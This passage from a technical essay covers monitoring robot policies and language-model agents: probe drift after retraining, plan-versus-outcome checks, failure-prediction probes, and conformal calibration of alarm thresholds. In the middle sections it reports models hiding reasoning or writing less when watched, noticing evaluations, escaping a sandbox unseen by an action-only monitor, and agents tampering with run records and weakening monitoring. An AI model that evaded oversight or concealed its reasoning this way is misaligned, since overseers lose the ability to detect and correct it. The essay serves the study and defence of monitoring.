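InkTag works because the application is trustworthy and reports its requests. Ordinary introspection can't rely on such reports, since the applications may be malicious too. Jain and colleagues still think that small changes to operating systems, designed to make them easier to verify, are promising.

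A robot policy could supply similar evidence by stating a target with each action chunk, such as "the plate, 20 cm ahead". The monitor would decode the chunk, calculate where the hand would finish, and compare that position with the plate's position in the camera image. The user's instruction would take the place of the application's request. Some robot policies already write a plan before they move, which makes part of this check possible. However, the plan is also an output of the policy, and retraining can change how the policy's outputs relate to its actions.

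### When retraining moves the code

A policy's developers may change the meaning of its internal vectors without intending to or noticing. For example, a latent action might consist of two numbers, (z₁, z₂), where z₁ records forward movement and z₂ sideways movement. A probe reads the forward movement as 10 × z₁ mm. A forward movement of 10 mm has the code (1, 0), so the probe correctly returns 10 mm.

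Suppose the developers retrain the model and the two numbers swap places. The code for the same movement is now (0, 1), so the old probe returns 0. The robot still moves correctly because the decoder changed along with the code. Someone watching the robot would see nothing wrong, even though the monitor's reading is off by the full size of the movement.

Nothing in the training objective need prevent this. In the linear latent action model that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the code is z = Co + Do′ and the predicted frame is Ao + Bz. Take any invertible matrix R and replace C with RC, D with RD, and B with BR⁻¹. The new code is Rz, and the prediction becomes

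Ao + BR⁻¹(Rz) = Ao + Bz

The prediction is the same, and so is the reconstruction loss. Two training runs on identical data could therefore produce different codes with equally good predictions. A probe with weights M would need weights MR⁻¹ to give the same answer as before.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters, so it may change the code less than training from scratch would. But even a small change can matter if a verdict is close to the monitor's threshold. In language models, the activation readers that Karvonen and colleagues trained could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always make internal vectors unreadable. This doesn't establish that a probe fitted to a robot policy's movements would remain accurate after an update.

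Different parts of a policy also drift for different reasons. New scaling statistics can change what a binned token means, while a frozen tokenizer stays the same. Later changes to the rest of the network don't affect a probe that reads a frozen encoder, but continued training can affect a probe on a layer that isn't frozen.

In introspection, the corresponding safeguard is to prevent changes to the kernel's code, which all the interpreters that Jain and colleagues surveyed depend on. A policy's developer could check a hash of the parameters before the monitor starts. If the hash matches, the network still computes the same function from input to vector. The probe can still be wrong if the policy meets scenes unlike those the probe was fitted on.

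When the hash changes, the developer needs to test the probe again. For example, they could keep 500 recorded scenes with known hand movements, run the updated policy on them, and compare the probe's readings with those of the joint sensors. If the errors have grown, they can refit the probe on separate examples. This is practical for hand movements, which the sensors measure, but harder for a property such as "the policy expects the glass to contain water", which the robot cannot measure separately.

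### Stated reasoning as a self-report

When a policy writes out a plan or its reasoning before acting, the monitor receives text in the same terms as its rules. This text is a self-report, so it closes the semantic gap only to the extent that it is accurate, and its accuracy depends on the policy being judged.

Introspection code inside the guest has the same weakness, since the kernel can give it a false list of processes even when the hypervisor protects the code. Similarly, a policy's reasoning log can be incomplete or inaccurate even when it is protected from tampering.

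A self-report can also be wrong without any attempt to mislead. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines this in reasoning VLAs, which write a short plan before producing actions. In one example, the written plan was to pick up a tin of soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks in one set of experiments, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from actions that didn't carry them out.

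This happens because training treats the text and the actions as separate targets. One part of the loss rewards text that resembles the plans in the training data, and another rewards actions that resemble the demonstrations. Neither part directly rewards agreement between the policy's own plan and the outcome of its actions.

### Checking a plan against its outcome

Wu and colleagues added a check at run time, which they call SEAL. Each time the policy writes a new plan, SEAL does the following:

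1. It samples up to ten action sequences from the policy. Each one continues until the policy is ready to write its next plan.
2. It predicts the outcome of each sequence in a simulator.
3. It gives GPT-4o the plan, the first image of the episode and the predicted final image, and asks whether the outcome fulfils the plan.
4. It executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

The policy was a version of π0 that the researchers had trained to write plans. With SEAL, it completed 94% to 97% of familiar simulated tasks, more than with any of the three comparison methods. Its success rate stayed above 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. It fell to 45% when they changed the camera angle and background, but this was still the best result among the methods tested. Each task had 50 trials. With ten candidates, the system took 347 milliseconds,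 compared with 3.7 seconds for FOREWARN, although the two figures come from different set-ups.

Checking ten candidates instead of one improved success on new combinations of familiar skills by 15%. But the verifier can only choose among the actions that the policy offers. Suppose it accepts 90% of sequences that match the plan and 10% of those that don't. The first accepted sequence then matches the plan 90% of the time if half the candidates match, but only half the time if one in ten matches, because the verifier accepts as many wrong sequences as right ones in that case.

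The experiments ran in simulation, where running a second copy of the environment gives very accurate predictions. A real robot would need a world model or a detailed virtual replica of the scene, which would add its own errors. GPT-4o also misjudged fine contact between the gripper and objects, as well as scenes where something blocked the view. A rule about fingers in a glass is hardest to check under these conditions.

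The verifier might miss a violation of that rule because it compares only an early image with the final one. A gripper that dipped into the water on its way to the plate might leave no sign in either. The verifier also checks only whether the outcome matches the plan, so if the policy planned to put its fingers in the glass and did so, the sequence would pass. A safety monitor would therefore also have to compare the plan with the rule.

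SEAL thus tests the plan instead of treating it as proof of what the robot will do. InkTag is similar, but its hypervisor can exactly check the evidence that comes with claims, whereas SEAL depends on predicted images and a fallible model.

### How much written reasoning reveals

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, at much greater length than robots do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) to mean how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning text is an important part of that evidence, but a model may be able to do the task without writing its reasoning down, or to leave things out when it does.

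AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected.

According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems estimated to take such a student up to about 6 minutes. These results suggest that people who design monitors can no longer assume that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a moderately hard problem.

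AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests used explicit instructions, they measure how well models can omit content when asked and don't show how often they omit it in ordinary use.

This ability had looked weaker in March 2026, when OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The paper found that the leading reasoning models had little such control and presented this limitation as reassuring. The two sets of tests may not be directly comparable, but given AISI's results, it would be unwise to assume the limitation is permanent.

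OpenAI's later study of the causes supports the same conclusion. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they control what they write. Reasoning without writing improved with some changes in architecture and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. The study calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

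The link with perplexity matters because pretraining trains models to predict text better. If better prediction also reduces the need for written reasoning, ordinary progress will weaken this source of evidence even if nobody intends it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and urges all leading laboratories to publish both measurements.

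### Behaviour under observation

The defences against altered layouts assume that a system behaves the same way during training and in use. Evidence from language models now casts doubt on a similar assumption. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

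A system can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. But a developer who measures how informative its reasoning is during testing can't assume it will be equally informative in use. The drop in written reasoning is more direct evidence, since the monitor's presence changed the signal it was meant to read.

Monitoring only a model's actions, and not its reasoning, doesn't avoid the problem. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an action-only monitor in 45% of the attempts it didn't refuse, compared with 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT and less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.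 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### The case for and against relying on self-reports

The best argument for reading a policy's reasoning is that the reasoning may contain information that the actions don't. For instance, if an agent writes down why it is changing the file that schedules recurring jobs, the monitor can compare that reason with the user's request. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

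In real incidents, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网, the agents' reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself.

However, reasoning text can be incomplete, and it is becoming less revealing. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation for the model, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that monitoring reasoning text misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. It still recommended using the method alongside others and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect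 it.

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to mislead that monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an alternative that uses neither a monitor nor labels during training. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, measured as mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H measures uncertainty, so the reward is higher when knowing the reasoning leaves less doubt about what the model will output. The researchers had made the reasoning of three models less informative in different ways, and the method improved monitorability in all three. In models they had not altered this way, it helped both monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

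This result is evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that the method would keep working on more capable models. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the text means what a reader thinks it means. Text in a private code could predict the output perfectly and still be unreadable to a monitor, so the semantic gap would reappear in the text itself.

The evidence favours using self-reports, but an admission of a harmful plan is a much better reason to stop an action than a harmless account is to allow one. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, that its reasoning mentions the harm in 60% of those cases, and that the monitor wrongly finds such a mention in 1% of harmless cases. Finding a mention then raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 38%, but finding none lowers it only to about 0.4%. If models become better at leaving harmful plans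 out of their reasoning and the 60% falls to 20%, finding no mention lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.8%.

A robot's plan is easier to test than an agent's stated reasons for its actions. If the plan is to lift a plate, the cameras and joint sensors will soon show whether the hand went to the plate or to a glass. No sensor can confirm why a coding agent edited a file, so a monitor that relies on the agent's stated reason runs a greater risk of judging the edit by a false one.

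## Measuring how often the monitor is right

A monitor can miss a failure or interrupt acceptable work, and a useful test measures how often it does each. Researchers usually test robot monitors on recorded attempts at a task, called episodes. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a failure, which tasks they use and how they set the alarm threshold.

### A test procedure

1. **Define the failure and its onset.** An alarm that comes after a glass has tipped over can't prevent the spill, so the test needs the time of the failure as well as the outcome. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, define the onset as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or when it stalls so badly that someone would need to step in. If the robot behaves sensibly but runs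 out of time, the onset is the end of the episode.
2. **Split the data by task as well as by episode.** If the training and test episodes all come from the same tasks, the test can't show how the monitor copes with a new one. The developer should therefore keep some whole tasks out of training and calibration.
3. **Choose the threshold on separate data.** A threshold chosen on the test episodes will look better than it is. Podolinsky and colleagues use 65% of the episodes from familiar tasks for training, 15% for selecting a version of the model, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for testing. All episodes from the new tasks form a second test.
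4. **Report false alarms, early detections and abstentions.** The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes that the monitor flags at any point. The early-detection rate is the share of failed episodes that it flags at or before the onset. An abstention means that the calibration method found no threshold that met the developer's targets.

A developer should also report these rates for each type of failure, because an overall rate can hide a weakness, as it did for the latent safety filters in the maze.

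If scoring ignores when a failure began, an alarm based only on elapsed time could get a perfect score. In many simulations, an episode ends when the robot succeeds, while a failed episode runs until the time limit. If every success takes less than 30 seconds and the limit is 60, an alarm at 31 seconds detects every failure with no false alarms, but usually too late to help. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) ended each episode at success or after 220 actions, and reduced this problem by comparing monitors at a fixed point, after 60 actions.

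### VLA-TuG

Podolinsky and colleagues built VLA-TuG, a monitor that probes the internal vectors of two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Each time the policy produces an action chunk, VLA-TuG averages the vectors for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into one list of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM, a small network that carries forward a summary of earlier steps, takes this list and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1 and a predicted failure type. This takes 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with the 54 milliseconds GR00T takes to generate its actions.

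The public dataset contains 3,180 simulated episodes, of which 1,537 failed. Most come from 218 tasks in the LIBERO-X benchmark. The rest come from LIBERO-10, where the researchers partly blocked the camera's view in half the episodes to produce enough failures. They also recorded 399 episodes on a real robot arm.

A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the onset and type of each failure from video, then refined the onset using a slowed clip. This cost about one cent per failed episode, but the early-detection scores therefore measure agreement with Gemini's labels. To check how much the timing mattered, the researchers moved every onset one and two seconds later. The ranking of monitors on LIBERO-X didn't change, but on the real robot a one-second shift put a competing probe ahead of VLA-TuG. The check doesn't cover labels that were already too late, or errors that vary between episodes.

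Researchers also disagree about how to label the training data. *SAFE* (2025), the source of the competing probe, labels every step of a failed episode as a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object that this mislabels normal behaviour, as when a robot grasps a carrot correctly and fails only when it tries to put it in a bowl. Their method learns which steps best separate failures from successes using only the outcome of each episode. Its alarms came close to the annotated onsets even though it had not trained on those annotations.

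VLA-TuG labels every step up to the onset of failure as a failure and ignores later steps, so that it learns what precedes a failure. Park and colleagues' objection still applies, because the good grasp is also labelled a failure. Even so, this labelling worked better on LIBERO-X than three alternatives, one of which marked only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset. The alternatives reduced the early-detection score by 24% to 50% on average.

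### Early detection on familiar and new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues plot a monitor's early-detection rate against its false-alarm rate, then score the monitor by its average early-detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A score of 47.9 therefore doesn't mean that the monitor catches 47.9% of failures at any particular setting. A monitor that flagged episodes at random as they began would score 20, because its early-detection rate would equal its false-alarm rate.

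The table gives scores for familiar tasks, then new ones. SAFE-LSTM is the LSTM version of SAFE. The Mahalanobis method determines whether an internal vector is closer to vectors from past failures or past successes, allowing for how much the vectors normally vary in each direction.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1, 47.9 | 75.5, 34.9 | 85.7, 40.2 |
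| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5, 47.4 | 74.1, 51.2 | 70.7, 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9, 40.2 | 64.6, 40.4 | 69.6, 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0, 47.0 | 64.7, 41.2 | 64.4, 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8, 39.0 | 62.5, 30.1 | 71.2, 15.9 |
| Real robot | 47.6, 25.8 | 44.5, 25.1 | 43.0, 19.6 |

Every score in the table is lower on new tasks. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, the Mahalanobis method had the best score on familiar tasks, but its score fell by more than half on new ones. Someone who tested only on familiar tasks would have chosen it over VLA-TuG.

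Of nine methods, VLA-TuG scored best on new tasks in four of the six settings. Its advantage on LIBERO-10 with π0.5 is uncertain because its score had a standard deviation of 20.9 across choices of new tasks. On the real robot, both learned probes scored only slightly above the 20 expected from random alarms.

### How conformal calibration works

A score becomes an alarm only when the developer sets a threshold. Many robot monitors use conformal prediction for this, the method behind the robot that asked for help with ambiguous instructions. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general procedure. For a monitor with a fixed threshold, it works as follows:

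1. Collect n successful episodes that the monitor did not train on.
2. Record the highest failure score in each episode.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm when the score in a new episode exceeds the threshold.

With 99 episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new episode is also a success and comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

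The guarantee holds no matter how poor the score is, as with the latent safety filters. If the score were random noise, the monitor would still raise false alarms in 5% of successes, but it would detect only about 5% of failures.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so any one threshold may have a false-alarm rate somewhat above 5%. The method needs enough data, because with 13 successes, k would be 14 and no threshold could guarantee a rate of 5% or less. In the real-robot test of VLA-TuG, each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successes.

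### Certifying both rates together

This use of conformal calibration limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects anything. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use the method of *Learn then Test* (2021) to certify both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. They try 181 thresholds and accept one only if the calibration data provide strong evidence that it meets both targets. If the test episodes resemble the calibration episodes, there is at least a 90% chance that every accepted threshold meets both.

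The method requires strong evidence because, when many thresholds are tested, one could pass by luck. With 80 successful calibration episodes and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold with a true rate of exactly 20% would cause 16 false alarms on average. Under the study's settings, a threshold passes only if it causes six or fewer. For a target of 10%, the limit is one false alarm, which helps explain why the method certified none of the runs at that level.

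Each of the 14 runs on LIBERO-X had its own training and calibration. For each false-alarm target, the table shows the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False-alarm target held on new tasks | Early-detection target held on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | – |
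| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On familiar tasks, both targets were met in every certified run. On new tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. At targets of 15% or higher, the method left 4 to 7 of the 14 runs uncertified. A developer whose monitor is not certified knows before deployment that it needs more data or weaker targets.

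Ordinary conformal calibration met the same false-alarm targets on new tasks in at most 21% of runs. This comparison favours joint calibration, because the figures for joint calibration exclude the runs it did not certify. Joint calibration also used stricter thresholds. At the 20% target on familiar tasks, it had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and detected 58.1% of failures early, compared with 19.2% and 72.9% for the conformal method. Part of its advantage on new tasks therefore came from stricter thresholds, which also miss more failures.

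The percentages are also rough, because six of the 14 runs used only two sets of new tasks between them. The 20% and 35% targets are modest, since a monitor that meets both may still miss, or catch too late, almost two thirds of failures.

### Why the guarantee fails under distribution shift

Both calibration methods assume that the calibration episodes and the new episode are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If someone shuffled them together, nobody could tell from the data which was new. A new task, a dim kitchen or an updated policy can break this assumption.

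Suppose a threshold of 0.6 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and another 30% of successful episodes have a highest score between 0.4 and 0.6. If dim light raises every score by 0.2, those episodes cross the threshold too, and the false-alarm rate rises to 35% even though the robot still succeeds. This problem would not be visible in the calibration data.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that no method can guarantee the target rate under an arbitrary new distribution. The increase in errors can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. In the dim kitchen this distance is at least 0.3. But calculating it directly requires knowing both distributions, which a robot developer rarely does.

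Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where coverage is the probability that the guarantee holds for a new case, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if example i and the new case swapped places. A developer can reduce the loss by giving older, less similar examples less weight. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. This helps when conditions change gradually, but a robot that starts a new task has no recent examples of it.

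The developer can also create some of the expected changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added episodes with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot running π0 under new conditions, SAFE scored 0.41 and the version with added episodes scored 0.54. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73. Constant alarms score well on F1 when most episodes fail, because F1 gives no credit for raising no alarm during a successful episode. Even so, the result shows that a threshold set under one set of conditions can work badly under another.

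A monitor that flags everything unfamiliar as a failure can often be wrong. Zhu and colleagues changed the lighting, camera, layout, wording or other conditions in 1,400 simulated episodes, and the robot still succeeded in 751, so such a monitor would have raised 751 false alarms. Unfamiliar input is better evidence that the calibration may no longer apply than that the robot is about to fail.

### Internal vectors, actions and video

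A monitor can use internal vectors, the policy's actions, or video of the robot. These signals reveal different failures and require different data.

SAFE has two versions, an LSTM and a simpler network that adds up a risk estimate from each step. Both learn from successes and failures on several tasks. The researchers measured how often a failed episode got a higher risk score than a successful one; random guessing would give 50%. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, the simpler version reached 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones.

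*Progress probes* use internal vectors without needing any failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate what share of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with the share that should remain at time t, given the average length μ of a successful episode:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

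If successful episodes last 20 seconds on average, 40% of the task should remain after 12 seconds. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the robot is behind schedule and the score is 0.3. The score keeps rising while the robot is stuck. A robot that is slow but succeeding may also trigger an alarm.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC in detail. STAC checks for inconsistent actions. A policy that outputs action chunks often plans the same moment twice, because it carries out only the first few actions of a chunk before planning again. STAC samples many possible chunks at each planning step, measures how much the sets from consecutive steps differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the episode. A policy that keeps switching between passing a glass on the left and on the right would get a high score.

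STAC often misses policies that consistently do the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. It detected only 44% of these failures in simulation. Agia therefore combined it with a vision-language model that used video to judge whether the robot was making progress. Together they detected 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. GPT-4o, one of the models Agia used, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision.

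In a real-robot test with ten successes and ten failures, STAC detected eight failures and the vision-language model detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. With so few trials, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of about 69%.

STAC did much worse in later comparisons on VLAs. In the SAFE study, it averaged 65% on new tasks in the three set-ups where it applied, while the simpler version of SAFE averaged 80%. That study drew only 10 samples per step, instead of the 256 in STAC's original test, because sampling from a large policy is slow.

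Bhardwaj and colleagues compared monitoring internal vectors with monitoring video on 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. The video monitor was Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to judge progress from robot videos. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by different points in the episode, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | 25% elapsed | 50% | 75% | 100% |
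|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Robometer, tuned on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |
| Robometer, not tuned | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |

The simpler version of SAFE detected the most failures by the end of the episode but was among the slowest to detect them. Detection times are given as shares of the episode, so they don't show how many alarms came before the onset of failure. Robometer improved a great deal with tuning and then did about as well as SAFE-LSTM, but it took 550 milliseconds per judgement, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for the progress probe.

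Some failures give little warning in any of these signals. On a real robot, coffee beans sometimes spilled by chance while the policy was acting normally, and the spill covered only a small part of the image. The progress probe scored 0.26 at ranking moments before and after these failures, where random guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.84 on the same task in a separate test that left some tasks out of training. Each task had only ten failures and ten successes, so results for single tasks are unreliable.

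### Base rates

Even accurate monitors can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Let π be the share of episodes that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is right is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If 30% of episodes fail, 1,000 episodes contain 300 failures. The monitor detects 270 of them and raises 35 false alarms, so an alarm is right 89% of the time. If only 1% of episodes fail, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates detects 9 of the 10 failures and raises about 50 false alarms, so an alarm is right 15% of the time.

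Research datasets contain many failures because researchers need them to train and test monitors. In the LIBERO-X data, 58% of episodes failed. At that rate, if a monitor meets Podolinsky and colleagues' targets of 20% false alarms and 35% early detections, at least 71% of its alarms will be right. For a robot that fails in 1% of episodes, that minimum would be less than 2%.

If 1% of episodes fail, a monitor that detects 90% of failures would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half its alarms to be right. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need about 330 successful episodes without a false alarm. The calibration sets for LIBERO-X contained 66 to 90 successful episodes.

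How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. Fifty unnecessary two-second pauses in 1,000 episodes may be acceptable, but fifty unnecessary calls to a human operator may lead the operator to ignore the alarms.

### Failures missing from these tests

In these tests, failure means the robot didn't complete its task. If a robot cleared the dinner table but dipped its gripper in the guest's water, the episode would count as a success, and any alarm would count as a false alarm. An episode in which the robot did no harm but ran out of time would count as a failure. Testing a monitor for the water rule therefore requires episodes that someone has labelled for that rule.

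A monitor can raise a correct alarm without identifying what the robot is doing. On new LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG's first guess at the type of failure was right in 20% to 26% of cases, averaged over the types, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common type. If an operator needs a description, the developer has to test the description's accuracy separately, as Wu and colleagues did for FOREWARN's narrations.

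The failures in these datasets are accidents, such as missed grasps, wrong objects and stalls. A policy that carried out a harmful plan smoothly might produce consistent actions and normal progress, leaving STAC and the progress probe little to detect. A probe trained on accidents might not recognize such a plan either. The detection rates above were not measured on policies that mislead their monitors, so they are evidence only about the weak semantic gap.

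Most of the evidence also comes from simulation, where researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times and check the outcome automatically. VLA-TuG's early-detection score on new tasks was between 39 and 48 in simulation but 25.8 on the real robot. The tasks and training data also differed, so the move to a real robot may not explain the whole drop. The real-robot test had too few episodes to certify useful targets for both rates.

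Tests on recorded episodes don't measure whether an alarm leads to a better outcome. In one real-robot demonstration, VLA-TuG's alarm paused the arm before it missed a toy mushroom, and a correction to its position led to a successful grasp. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work.
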